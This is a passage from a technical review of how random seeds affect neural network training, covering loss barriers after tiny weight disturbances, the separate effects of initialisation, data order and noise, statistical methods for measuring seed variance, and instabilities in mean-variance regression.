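The main test trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps, reaching about 89% test accuracy. Disturbing the weights by 0.01% at the start of training produced a large barrier. Kwok and colleagues then applied disturbances on this scale to fewer and fewer weights and found that changing a single weight out of about a million was still enough. Such a change is well below the rounding noise of ordinary parallel hardware.

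The same disturbances caused much smaller barriers when they came 0.5% of the way through training, after about 125 steps, or a third of the first pass through the data. The step size was still rising from zero then, in a standard warm-up that lasted for the first 2% of training. Sensitivity kept falling afterwards, and halfway through training only very large disturbances, of about 10%, caused any barrier. A wider, shallower network with a longer warm-up was more stable, but disturbing it at the start still caused barriers.

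At the start of training, extra gradients and random noise both led to high barriers, so the direction of the disturbance made little difference. Later, the networks were more sensitive to extra gradients than to random noise. This suggests that the early instability comes mainly from the state of the untrained network.

Frankle and colleagues introduced the method in 2020, in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, but they gave the two copies different batches from step t onwards instead of a single disturbance. Copies made after an early period finished with no barrier between them. Fort and colleagues reported a similar early period in the same year, and found that a linear approximation describes training fairly well after that period. The linear theory in the previous section may therefore fit the later part of an ordinary run better than the beginning. In 2021,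 Summers and Dinneen showed that changing one bit in the starting weights could lead to a very different network.

Kwok and colleagues found lower barriers when they disturbed a run once than when they used different batches for the rest of the run, so their single-disturbance results probably understate how far ordinary runs separate.

### Reordered neurons or different functions

Swapping neurons alone can create a barrier, so the disturbed copies might have computed the same function with their neurons in a different order. Kwok and colleagues tested this with an algorithm that reorders one network's neurons to bring its weights as close as possible to the other's, but the barriers did not fall. The algorithm may have missed the best ordering, so this result does not quite rule out the explanation. But the same kind of matching does lower barriers between networks with different initialisations,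 so it is less likely to have failed here.

Two other measurements also suggest that the functions differed. The outputs of the last block of hidden layers were less alike after earlier and larger disturbances. And when Kwok and colleagues averaged the outputs of the original and disturbed networks, accuracy rose more for pairs whose hidden layers were less alike. Averaging two copies of one function would gain nothing. (A larger image model that they fine-tuned on a 100-class version of CIFAR did not show this pattern.)

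Kwok and colleagues call this sensitivity the butterfly effect, after the idea in chaos theory that a tiny change in the weather now can alter it completely later. In a chaotic system, a small gap ε between two paths typically grows as

gap after t steps ≈ ε exp(λt), with λ > 0

until it is about as large as the system allows. A smaller initial gap therefore takes longer to reach a given size. Neither the distance between the ResNet-20 copies nor the barrier between them grew exponentially, and their growth looked almost the same for every size of disturbance. "Chaos" is thus a loose analogy for what happens in these networks, and the actual mechanism is still unknown.

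### Starting from a trained network

Fine-tuning means training an already trained network further on a new task. It usually begins well past the sensitive period, so we would expect runs to stay closer together, and for image models they mostly did. Kwok and colleagues trained a larger classifier, ResNet-50, on CIFAR-100 and then fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. Disturbances of up to 1% left barriers that rounded to zero, even at the start of fine-tuning. The same classifier had large barriers when it was trained from random weights.

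The weights of the fine-tuned copies still moved apart. Their final distance was 39.4 after a disturbance of 0.001% and 40.4 after a disturbance a thousand times larger. The copies had evidently drifted to different places within one low-loss region, where networks can still give different predictions, as the two-weight model shows.

More pre-training did not always lower the barriers between language models. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned versions of BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words, that had been pre-trained for 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps. On two tasks, judging whether a sentence answers a question and whether one sentence follows from another, the version with the most pre-training had the largest barriers. It also had the best accuracy after fine-tuning, with 91% on the question task against 89% and 84% for the others. When they fine-tuned OLMo, a text generator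 with about a billion weights, on school mathematics problems, versions from later in pre-training also tended to have higher barriers.

Kwok and colleagues suggest that very long pre-training may fit a network so closely to its original data that the network becomes brittle. They did not test this explanation, and each of their fine-tuning results averages only two runs. Earlier and larger disturbances led to higher barriers in the language models, as they had in the image models.

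### When language models separate

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides the best record for language models trained from scratch. It covers five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds per size and 143,000 training steps per run. The seeds changed both the initialisation and the data order, so these runs can show when models separate but not which source separates them.

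Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared five seeds at each size. Their measure was the average KL divergence between two models' predictions for the next word, which is zero when the predictions are identical. They found four phases:

| Steps | Difference between seeds | What the models predict |
|---|---|---|
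| 0 to 16 | Almost constant | Every word is about equally likely |
| 16 to 256 | Falls sharply | Common words are likelier, whatever the context |
| 256 to 2,000 | Rises sharply | Predictions begin to depend on the context |
| After 2,000 | Falls slowly, faster in larger models | Predictions make more use of distant context |

Between steps 256 and 2,000, roughly 0.2% to 1.4% of the way through training, every model's loss kept falling while the models became less alike. This period is not directly comparable to the sensitive period of ResNet-20 because the two experiments measure different things. Kwok and colleagues found when a disturbance matters for the end of the run, whereas Fehlauer and colleagues found when the outputs begin to differ, which could be later than the moment that made them differ. The step size was also still rising for much of the period between steps 256 and 2,000,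 which may have affected the timing.

The smallest models' predictions differed between seeds about as much after training as before it. The larger models' predictions became more similar, but not equally for all words. They were largely similar for frequent words and for grammatical words such as "the", and differed more for nouns and verbs. For rare words, they differed more than they had before training, when all the models gave nearly uniform predictions.

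Van der Wal and colleagues instead compared the models' answers to multiple-choice questions using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for identical answers and 0 for chance agreement. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and then stayed there. The early peak probably means only that all the models were picking the same wrong answers. This measure shows no late recovery, perhaps because two models' probabilities can move closer together without changing which answer each model ranks highest.

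### Four sources in one image generator

Researchers compare the sources of randomness by varying one and holding the others fixed. *The FID Lottery* (Dufour, Efros and Pérez, 2026) does this for an image-generating model. Training this model involves a source of randomness that classifiers lack. At every step, the loss calculation adds fresh random noise to the training images, and the network learns to undo it.

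The outcome measure was the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a standard score for image generators, where lower is better. FID compares 50,000 generated images with real images, using the mean and spread of the features that a fixed image network computes from each group. Every trained network generated ten sets of images, and the table shows how much the average score varied between networks.

| What varied between runs | Runs | Standard deviation of FID | Variance |
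|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 25 | 0.438 | 0.192 |
| Training noise only | 25 | 0.336 | 0.113 |
| Initialisation only | 25 | 0.294 | 0.086 |
| Data order only | 24 | 0.221 | 0.049 |
| Hardware rounding only | 24 | 0.047 | 0.002 |

The full spread was about 1.3% of the average FID of 34.7, and 3.2 times as large as the spread from generating new images with the same network. No single source in the table dominates, and the order of the top three is uncertain because a standard deviation estimated from 25 runs has a margin of error of about 14%. Training noise and initialisation are therefore too close to rank, though data order does seem to matter less than training noise.

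Hardware rounding had a surprisingly small effect on the image generators, given that a change smaller than rounding noise was enough to separate two ResNet-20 runs. The generators' final weights typically differed by 5% to 6% relative to their size, but their FID scores hardly differed. This may be because FID describes a whole set of images, so two networks can produce different individual images and still have the same score. The generators may also have been less sensitive to small changes than ResNet-20. Dufour and colleagues did not measure barriers, so we cannot distinguish between these explanations from their results.

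### Why the variances do not add up

If each source added its own random amount to the score, the total variance would be the sum of the variances from each source. The variances measured by varying training noise, initialisation and data order one at a time sum to 0.248, which is 29% more than the 0.192 measured with everything varying. The corresponding standard deviations are 0.498 predicted and 0.438 measured.

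The random draws are independent, but their effects can interact. Suppose there are two initialisations and two data orders. The first initialisation scores 34 with the first order and 36 with the second, and the second initialisation does the reverse. Varying only the initialisation gives scores of 34 and 36, which have a variance of 1, and so does varying only the order. Varying both gives the same two scores equally often, so the variance is still 1, not 2, the sum of the separate variances. All of the variance comes from the interaction between initialisation and order, and each single-source experiment counts it in full.

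The same thing happens with three sources. Averaged over the values held fixed, each single-source variance includes that source's own effect and all its interactions with the others. Their sum counts every two-way interaction twice and the three-way interaction three times. Interactions would therefore make the sum exceed the total variance, but each standard deviation has a margin of error of 14%, so the excess here could also be chance.

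Dufour and colleagues found stronger evidence in a second experiment, which combined ten initialisations with 15 pairings of data order and training noise. The initialisations ranked differently from one pairing to another, which would not happen if the effects simply added. The average correlation between two rankings was only 0.36, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The initialisation with the best average came first in just five of the 15 pairings, and most of the ten were among the best three in some pairings and the worst three in others. A good initialisation is therefore mostly good for a particular data order and noise. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) found a similar dependence on the combination in language models.

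Dufour and colleagues tracked models of four sizes from 200,000 to 2 million training steps and found that more training did not close the gap between seeds. The spread stayed at roughly 1% to 2% of the average score. A seed's rank at 200,000 steps correlated only moderately with its final rank (0.39 to 0.61), so runs can separate before it is clear which will end up better. For the largest model, the best seed took 1 million steps to reach the score that the worst seed reached after 2 million.

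### Initialisation and data order in language models

Language-model experiments also show that one source of randomness is enough to separate runs. *Pre-training under infinite compute* reports the standard deviation of the loss over five runs of a 300-million-weight model. It was 0.0082 when both sources varied, 0.0076 when only the initialisation varied and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. If the two sources had independent effects, the figure for both would have been 0.0105. Five runs are too few for exact comparisons, but the pattern is the same as in the image generators. Varying either source alone also gave most of the benefit of combining several models, with data order helping slightly more.

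*Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that larger models, with 1.3 billion weights, also show large differences in test scores between seeds. Substantial differences remained when all the runs used the same data order and only the initialisation changed.

Which source matters more may depend on what we measure. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) trained sets of three models with a billion weights each, then trained a classifier to tell which of the three had written a given text. Guessing would be right 33.3% of the time. Using word frequencies alone, the classifier was right 44.5% of the time when both initialisation and data order varied, about as often when only data order varied, and 38.0% of the time when only initialisation varied. Because 38.0% is above chance, initialisation seems likely to have a small effect on word frequencies,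 although Suzuki and colleagues conclude that it has none. In longer runs, the influence of the initial weights on the text faded as training went on.

According to *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026), an untrained language model already has a pattern of biases that depends on its seed, and statistical tests can match a trained model to its own starting weights. Models with different initialisations kept distinct patterns even when they trained on the same data in the same order.

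There is also weak evidence that data order affects the course of training more than initialisation does. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, estimated how far each training example moved a model towards its final weights. The topics of the most and least helpful examples changed during training in nearly the same way in three runs with different initialisations, but one of three runs with different data orders deviated somewhat.

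### Early and late batches

Data order can affect a run at two times. Early on, the batches influence which minimum the run approaches. Near a minimum, the most recent batches determine exactly where the weights are when training stops. In *How iteration composition influences convergence and stability in deep learning*, Dherin, Avelin and colleagues (2025) analyse this second effect by reversing the order in which the updates apply.

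Take a single weight w, and suppose that each batch has its own best value c, either 0 or 1 at random. Every step moves w halfway from its current position to the c of the current batch. After n steps,

w = cₙ/2 + cₙ₋₁/4 + … + c₁/2ⁿ + w₀/2ⁿ

The last batch has a coefficient of one half in the final weight, the one before it has a quarter, and the starting value w₀ soon has almost no influence. The weight never settles, because each new batch can move it by up to a half. In the reverse order, the first batch has a coefficient of one half and each new batch changes the result less than the one before, so the weight converges to a single value.

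Dherin and colleagues prove this convergence for any updates that bring all points closer together by at least a fixed factor, as gradient steps do near a well-shaped minimum. Reversing the order does not make seeds agree, because the value that w converges to depends on the first few batches and so varies between data orders as much as the moving weight does. The method also takes a lot of computation, since every new batch means repeating all the earlier updates from the start. Practitioners usually shrink the step size towards the end of training instead, which lets the weights settle in the normal order as well.

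The late effect also depends on batches having different best values of w. If every batch had the same best value c, w would converge to c in any order. An overparameterised network that can fit all its batches at once is closer to this case, so the order of its last batches should matter less than the order of its first.

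## How is the variability between seeds measured?

Most researchers measure the variability between seeds by the spread of a test score over several runs. This is easy to compute but can hide large differences between the learned functions, and in fully trained image classifiers most of the spread comes from the limited size of the test set. Other measures compare the networks' answers to individual examples, their output distributions, their hidden layers or their weights. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) calls measures functional if they compare outputs and representational if they compare the activity of hidden layers.

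| Measure | What it compares | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of a test score | One number per run | Which examples each run gets wrong |
| Disagreement | The answer to each example | Changes in confidence that leave the answer the same |
| Distance between output distributions | All of a run's outputs, pooled | Which example received which output |
| Similarity of hidden layers | Activity inside the network | How later layers use that activity |
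| Distance between weights | The weights themselves | Whether different weights compute the same function |

In regression, the seed variance V(x) replaces disagreement. The loss barrier belongs with the measures in the last row because it is also computed from the weights.

### The spread of a test score

Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a nine-layer classifier on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 seeds, at 30 seconds per run. Accuracy averaged 90.02% with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. The worst seed reached 89.01% and the best 90.83%, a gap that many computer vision researchers would accept as a real improvement. Training for twice as long, with 500 seeds, raised the average to 90.70% but reduced the standard deviation only to 0.20 points. The spread stopped shrinking once accuracy levelled off, so more training seemed unlikely to remove it.

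Picard also fine-tuned three pre-trained networks on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, using 50 seeds for each network. The standard deviations were about 0.1 points, and the best and worst seeds differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points. These figures probably understate the variation, because all runs of a network started from the same weights except in the last layer.

The gap between the best and worst seeds grows with the number of seeds we try. If scores follow a bell curve, the expected gap is 2.3 standard deviations for 5 seeds, 6.1 for 500 and 7.7 for 10,000. This predicts gaps of about 1.2 and 1.8 points for the two CIFAR-10 experiments, and the actual gaps were 1.27 and 1.82. The extreme seeds, which Picard called "black swans", are therefore about what we would expect from ordinary variation across many seeds.

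He worried mainly that researchers who adjust a method by trial and error and keep the best result also search over seeds without meaning to. He concluded that some seeds are intrinsically better than others, but a single test set cannot show this, because a seed that scores well may only have produced a network that happens to suit those test images.

### Lucky seeds on new data

In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained CIFAR-10 classifiers for 0, 4, 16 and 64 epochs, with 60,000 runs for each length. After 64 epochs, accuracy averaged 94.42% with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart.

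He then divided the 10,000 test images into two halves. A better network should do well on both. After four epochs, runs that did well on one half tended to do well on the other, but after 64 epochs this relation had almost disappeared. The best quarter of runs on the first half were only 0.02 points above average on the second, and the best run on the first half was not above average on the second.

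The errors behaved almost like independent coin flips. Let εᵢ be the share of runs that get image i wrong. If an error on one image has no bearing on errors elsewhere, the variance of the test error over n images is

(1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

If whether a run classifies one image correctly is independent of whether it classifies another correctly, the standard deviation of accuracy between runs should be 0.145 percentage points after 64 epochs. Jordan measured 0.149. In one pair of images, 36.2% of runs classified the first correctly and 60.7% the second. Under independence, 21.97% of runs would get both right, and 21.83% did. Among almost 50 million pairs, only five deviated from independence by more than two percentage points.

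The remaining variance is evidence of real differences between runs. The variance of a test score is the average covariance over all pairs of test images, including each image paired with itself. On an unlimited supply of images the self-pairs would have no weight, but on a finite test set they make up 1/n of all pairs. Removing their contribution gives an unbiased estimate of the variance in true error, meaning the error rate on unlimited data from the same source:

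true variance ≈ n/(n − 1) × [observed variance − (1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)]

The next table applies this to several kinds of training. The ImageNet and BERT figures each come from 1,000 runs. The BERT models learned to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing.

| Training | Observed standard deviation (points) | Estimated true standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4 epochs | 0.56 | 0.52 |
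| CIFAR-10, 64 epochs | 0.149 | 0.033 |
| ImageNet, 100 epochs | 0.118 | 0.034 |
| BERT-Base, fine-tuning | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| BERT-Large, fine-tuning | 2.24 | 2.08 |

About 95% of the variance in the scores of fully trained CIFAR-10 networks comes from the finite test set. Retraining such a network many times and keeping the best one would improve the reported score but barely improve accuracy on new images. BERT-Large runs do differ in their accuracy on new data, so trying several seeds helps.

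### The link to calibration

Jordan explains the size of the coin-flip noise by class-wise calibration, a regularity that Jiang and colleagues reported in 2021. If a training method has this property, then among all the images that 30% of runs classify as cats, 30% really are cats.

Suppose there are two classes, and a share q of runs predict "positive" for some input. Calibration means that such inputs are positive with probability q. A randomly chosen run is wrong if it predicts "negative" for a positive input or "positive" for a negative one. Each of these errors has probability q(1 − q), so the error rate at these inputs is 2q(1 − q).

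At any single input, a run is either right or wrong, with probabilities q and 1 − q in one order or the other. The variance of this coin flip is q(1 − q), half the error rate. Averaging over n test inputs gives

variance of the test error = error rate/(2n) + (1 − 1/n) × variance of the true error

With an error rate of 5% and 10,000 test images, the first term alone gives a standard deviation of 0.16 points, even if all the runs are equally good. Jordan tested the formula, without the second term, on all 511 ways of splitting the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups, and its predictions closely matched the measured spread (R² = 0.996). For k classes, he proved only that the variance is at least the error rate divided by nk.

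If the runs are calibrated, their error rate also predicts how often they disagree. When a fraction q of runs choose one of two classes, two randomly chosen runs disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), which is again the error rate. Jiang and colleagues proved that this equality holds for any number of classes. The CIFAR-10 networks of Bhojanapalli and colleagues, described in the first section, fit it well, with an error rate of 8.3% and disagreement of about 8%. Runs can therefore have nearly equal true accuracy and still disagree on one image in twelve.

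The coin-flip account fails when training is unstable, as with BERT-Large, or too short. It can also begin to fail while the spread in test scores barely changes. Doubling the step size in the CIFAR-10 experiment raised the observed standard deviation only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but it raised the estimated true variance fivefold. The account also applies only to new data from the same source as the test set, since true differences between the ImageNet runs were much larger on sketches than on photographs.

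### Distributions of outputs

Disagreement counts a change in output only if it changes the predicted class. Banerjee and colleagues instead use the output from which the class is predicted. For two classes, this is the logit gap, the network's score for one class minus its score for the other. The sign of the gap determines the predicted class, and its size shows how confident the network is.

Their test has three steps:

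1. For each run, compute the share of test images with a logit gap below t, for every value of t. This gives a curve that rises from 0 to 1.
2. Average the curves of many runs to get a reference.
3. Find the largest vertical distance between a new run's curve and the reference, and reject the run as atypical if this exceeds a threshold.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is nonparametric, meaning it assumes no particular shape for the distribution. With 4,000 images per curve and a false alarm rate of 1%, the threshold is √(ln 200/4,000), or about 0.036.

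With many images, the test rejects runs that differ only trivially from the reference. Banerjee and colleagues therefore let it ignore the fraction α of the run's outputs that fit the reference worst. The run's trimming level is the smallest α at which it passes, averaged over repeated random samples of the test images. A typical run has a trimming level close to zero.

In one experiment, small networks learned to tell vehicles from animals in CIFAR-10. Two of the networks had nearly the same accuracy (91.11% and 91.18%) but very different trimming levels (0.002 and 0.201). The second network disagreed with the other runs more often, on an average of 552 of 8,000 images compared with 472 for the first, and its confidence estimates were less accurate.

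The trimming level can also miss differences between runs. The test pools the outputs and draws separate samples of images for the two curves, so it never compares two outputs for the same image. If one run gives image A a gap of 3 and image B a gap of 1, and another run does the reverse, their curves are identical.

These small networks also show a limit to Jordan's conclusion about test scores. With two classes, disagreement is always twice the coin-flip variance, whether or not the runs are calibrated, so the finite test set contributes a variance of disagreement/(2n). Typical pairs disagreed on about 6% of the 8,000 images, which gives a standard deviation of 0.19 points. The measured standard deviation was 0.56 points, so most of the spread must reflect real differences in quality. The runs were also not calibrated, since their error rate was about 9%, higher than their disagreement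 rate.

One possible reason is the step size. Banerjee and colleagues kept it constant, so the last few batches could still move the weights noticeably, whereas Jordan reduced it to zero by the end of training. This explanation is consistent with the finding that varying only the batches gave almost the full spread (0.55 points), while varying only the initialisation gave 0.30 points.

### Hidden layers and weights

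Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced in 2019, compares how two networks represent the same n inputs. Put the activity of a hidden layer into a table A with one row per input and one column per neuron, and subtract each column's average. Do the same for the other network to get B. The n × n tables K = AAᵀ and L = BBᵀ show how similar each network makes every pair of inputs. In its simplest, linear form,

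CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

where each sum runs over all pairs i, j. CKA is 1 if the two tables are proportional and 0 if they have nothing in common. Reordering the neurons does not change K, so permutation symmetry has no effect on CKA.

Networks with high CKA can compute different functions. The three small networks in the first section, with output weights (1, 0), (0, 2) and (2, −2), have the same hidden neurons, so their CKA is exactly 1, but their outputs at x = 1 are 1, 0 and 2. It is also possible for networks with low CKA to compute the same function, because hidden layers can differ in ways that don't affect the output. In the first of these networks, for example, the second neuron has an output weight of zero, so changing its threshold would alter the hidden layer but not the output.

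Weights can be even more misleading. Ying, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding*, adapted a large pre-trained model of video, sound and text to predict the brain activity of people watching television. They left the model's own weights fixed and trained an adapter, which adds a product BA to some of the weight tables. A and B are thin tables that meet in a dimension of only 16, so the adapter has far fewer weights than the model. They trained 15 seeds and compared the changes that each adapter made, over all 105 pairs:

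| Change compared between seeds | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Weights | 0.026 |
| Output of a single adapted module | 0.151 |
| Features after one layer | 0.355 |
| Features after 16 layers | 0.595 |
| Features at the layer used for prediction | 0.860 |
| Predicted brain activity | 0.934 |

The last figure is a correlation, and the others are cosines, where 0 means two changes are at right angles. The 15 solutions look unrelated in weight space, but their predictions are nearly the same. The solutions look unrelated because the adapter's matrix A starts from random values and changes little during training, so each seed's update is confined to a different random subspace of 16 dimensions. Whatever the adapters compute, two such subspaces hardly overlap in a space with many more dimensions.

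The seed-specific part of a prediction was about a tenth of the size of the whole and had no correlation with the measured brain activity (−0.003). But all the runs began from the same pre-trained model, which makes agreement between seeds more likely. Ying and colleagues also compared the predictions using one shared readout, the final step from features to brain activity, so the 0.934 leaves out any differences between the seeds' own readouts.

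### How many seeds

A standard deviation estimated from a few runs is very uncertain. If the scores of n runs follow a normal distribution with true standard deviation σ, and s is the estimate from those runs, then (n − 1)s²/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For five runs, this quantity lies between 0.484 and 11.14 with 95% probability. Solving for σ gives a 95% confidence interval from √(4/11.14) = 0.60 to √(4/0.484) = 2.87 times s.

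| Seeds | 95% interval for the true standard deviation, as a multiple of the estimate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.28 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.87 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.83 |
| 30 | 0.80 to 1.34 |
| 100 | 0.88 to 1.16 |

Five seeds are rarely enough to show that one method is more stable than another. With five seeds per method, one method's standard deviation must be more than three times the other's for the difference to be significant at the 5% level.

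Comparing average scores can take fewer runs if the difference is large. If σ is the standard deviation between seeds, two single runs of the same method differ by less than 2.77σ in 95% of cases, so a smaller gap between two methods could easily be seed noise. Detecting a true difference d with 80% probability takes about 15.7σ²/d² runs per method. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) applies these rules to speech models. For one measure of unequal performance across accents, σ was 1.22, so detecting a difference of 0.5 would take 94 runs per system. That σ came from only six runs, and its 95% interval corresponds to about 37 to 560 runs per system, and the paper treats 94 as an order of magnitude.

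*ReScraper* (2026) found less variation between seeds than between its two training corpora. Five language models trained on one corpus had an average benchmark score of 0.154, and five trained on the other averaged 0.142, with standard deviations below 0.004. The worst model in the first group beat the best in the second, so five seeds per corpus were plenty to tell the corpora apart.

Pooling repeated runs from several configurations gives a better estimate of the noise with little extra compute. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) compares 16 configurations of a small language model, with five runs of one and two runs of each of the others. Half the squared difference within a pair estimates the variance, so the 15 pairs and the group of five together provide 19 degrees of freedom, as many as 20 runs of one configuration. Pooling them assumes that all the configurations are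 equally noisy. The pooled standard deviation of the loss was 0.0036. With one run per configuration, the estimated effect of a single ingredient would therefore have a standard error of about 0.0018. An earlier estimate of that standard error, made without repeated runs by assuming that most of the ingredients had no effect, was 0.0102, more than five times as high.

### Separating the sources

A crossed design trains every combination of several initialisations and several data orders, as Dufour and colleagues did for image generators. The score of each run is then

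score = overall average + effect of initialisation + effect of data order + interaction

How well an initialisation performs can depend on the data order. Averaging its scores over b data orders divides the variance from this interaction by b, which makes it easier to see how good the initialisation is in general. An experiment with one fixed data order cannot separate an initialisation's general merit from its interaction with that order. With only one run per combination, the measured interaction also includes hardware noise.

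Jordan varied initialisation, data order and image alterations one at a time, with 4,000 runs in each experiment. After 64 epochs, varying any one of them gave about as much spread as varying all three (for initialisation, 0.158 against 0.160 points). If varying initialisation alone produces all the variance, effects that do not involve initialisation must be close to zero. The same holds for data order and image alterations, so only the interaction of all three remains. This result suggests that no initialisation or data order was better in general. After four epochs, however, varying only the initialisation gave less spread than varying everything (0.38 against 0.45 points).

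### Seed noise in language-model benchmarks

For language models, "seed" can also refer to the random seed used when generating answers. A trained model often picks each word at random from its predicted probabilities, so it may answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine fixed models with 20 such seeds each. The standard deviations ranged from 5 to 15 points, and the variation was greatest on two mathematics contests with only 30 and 40 questions.

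*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes this prediction noise from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Comparing two models on the same questions removes much of the data noise, usually leaving prediction noise as the larger of the two. Averaging several answers to each question reduces prediction noise, and it nearly disappears if a model always picks the most likely word. In *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), the scores from three repeated runs of one such model had standard deviations below 0.5 points. The paper concludes that the choice of questions is the main source of uncertainty, but the model was not retrained between runs, so this result does not cover variability between training seeds.

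Retraining a model with a different seed can change its score more than choosing different test questions would. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) varied only the initialisation of an adapter and the data order, and tested every run on the same 1,000 questions. The variation between runs was about twice the ±3.4 points expected from the choice of questions. In *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026), scores for generated text had a standard deviation of 0.62 to 0.97 points between seeds. The choice of test items contributed a standard error of about 0.4 to 0.5 points, judging by the width of the reported intervals.

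A result can be statistically significant for one trained model and disappear on retraining with different seeds. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), increasing the training set from 2,000 to 2,348 examples improved a model's error score by 0.010, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. That interval accounted only for the choice of test items, and the improvement disappeared on retraining with three new seeds.

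Repeating a full pre-training run takes a lot of compute, so researchers look for substitutes. *Signal and Noise* (2025) defines seed noise as the standard deviation between full runs, after averaging the last few saved versions (checkpoints) of each run. It proposes the variation between the last checkpoints of a single run as a substitute that needs less compute. This captures late fluctuations but misses any lasting difference between runs. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) therefore counts checkpoints as repeated measurements of one run, and treats only separate runs as replications.

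Another shortcut is to repeat only the end of training. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) took a model with 1.6 billion weights at 90% of its training and finished it three times on different data. The average benchmark score had a standard deviation of 0.1 points. But the three versions shared the early period in which runs usually separate, so complete runs could differ more. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) acknowledges this limit by describing its own last-stage repeats as conditional on the shared start.

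Repeating the full training run with different seeds can show that some conclusions are much safer than others. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports results from three seeds for a language model trained with and without an extra first stage on artificial data. The extra stage raised the average benchmark score by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. Its effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so an experiment with only one seed could have shown either a gain or a loss.

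### Seeds in reported comparisons

Bethard examined the use of random seeds in 85 language-processing papers from 2015 to 2021 and judged it risky in 48. Half of the 48 used one fixed seed, usually for reproducibility, and the other half compared methods by varying only the seed. He objects to the second practice because an architecture's results also depend on settings such as the step size, so varying only the seed covers a small and possibly unrepresentative part of the results the architecture can produce.

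That objection applies to claims about architectures in general. If the claim is only that one complete recipe, with all its settings fixed, beats another, then variation between seeds is the right variation to measure.

Bethard also recommends choosing the best seed on validation data, as one would choose any other setting. Banerjee and colleagues suggest trying at least 30 seeds and picking one with high accuracy and a low trimming level. Among Jordan's BERT-Base runs, however, the top 15% on validation data were only 0.09 points above average on the test data. Choosing a seed is worthwhile only if the true differences between runs are large, which a researcher can easily check by seeing whether the same runs do well on two separate halves of the test set.

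## What happens to the fitted mean and the fitted noise level in regression?

In mean-variance regression, which Nix and Weigend introduced in 1994, a model predicts both a mean and a noise level for each input. For a house, it might predict a price and how far the real price is likely to be from that figure. Models trained from different seeds can therefore differ in their noise levels as well as their means. Without penalties, the best noise level at a training point is the size of the model's error there, and the loss keeps falling as that error shrinks. Penalties can prevent this, but at some penalty settings the model from one seed still fits the noise while the model from another misses the pattern.

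### A loss with no minimum

Let μ(x) be the predicted mean and Λ(x) the predicted precision, which is one divided by the variance. The noise level is the standard deviation, 1/√Λ. At a training point with target y and residual r = y − μ(x), the loss is

½[Λr² − log Λ]

Apart from a constant, this loss is the negative log of the probability density that a normal distribution with that mean and precision gives to the target. The first term increases the penalty for errors when the precision is high, and the second lowers the loss as the precision rises.

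For a fixed residual r, the slope of the loss with respect to Λ is ½(r² − 1/Λ). It is zero at Λ = 1/r², where the noise level equals the size of the residual. Substituting this value gives a loss of ½ + log|r|, which falls without limit as r goes to zero.

Suppose networks trained from two seeds have residuals of 0.1 and 0.01 at the same training point. The precisions that minimise the loss there are 100 and 10,000, so the fitted noise levels differ by a factor of ten, and the losses are −1.80 and −4.11. The predicted means differ by at most 0.11.

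An overparameterised network can shrink its training residuals towards zero even when the targets are very noisy. The fitted noise level then depends on how closely the run has fitted each point when training stops, and is a poor measure of the noise in the data. A run that interpolates the data cannot lower its squared error any further, but if the loss also includes a fitted noise level, the run can always lower it by raising the precision.

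### How early differences grow

The loss also changes which points the mean fits. A training point pulls on the mean with a strength of Λ|r|. If the precision has reached its best value, 1/r², the pull is 1/|r|, so a point with a residual of 0.01 pulls ten times as hard as one with a residual of 0.1. With squared error the pull is |r|, and the badly fitted point pulls harder. Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, call this a "rich get richer" effect. (Heteroscedastic noise is noise whose level varies with the input.)

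One demonstration used a sine curve with very little noise. Networks trained with squared error fitted the curve after about 100,000 updates. With the mean-variance loss, the average error over ten seeds was still high after 10 million updates. These networks fitted one part of the curve first and assigned a high noise level to the rest, which then had almost no influence on training.

The loss can also have several local minima, so the starting point may determine the fit. *Optimal Training of Mean Variance Estimation Neural Networks* (Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes, 2023) gives an example with 100 targets scattered around 2 (standard deviation 0.5) and 100 around 5 (standard deviation 0.1). The model has one mean for all the targets but a separate noise level for each group. One minimum has a mean of about 2 and noise levels of about 0.5 and 3, and the other has a mean of about 5 and noise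 levels of about 3 and 0.1. The average losses are roughly 0.7 and −0.1, so the second minimum is better, but gradient descent from a mean near 2 would settle at the first.

### Two penalties and five regions

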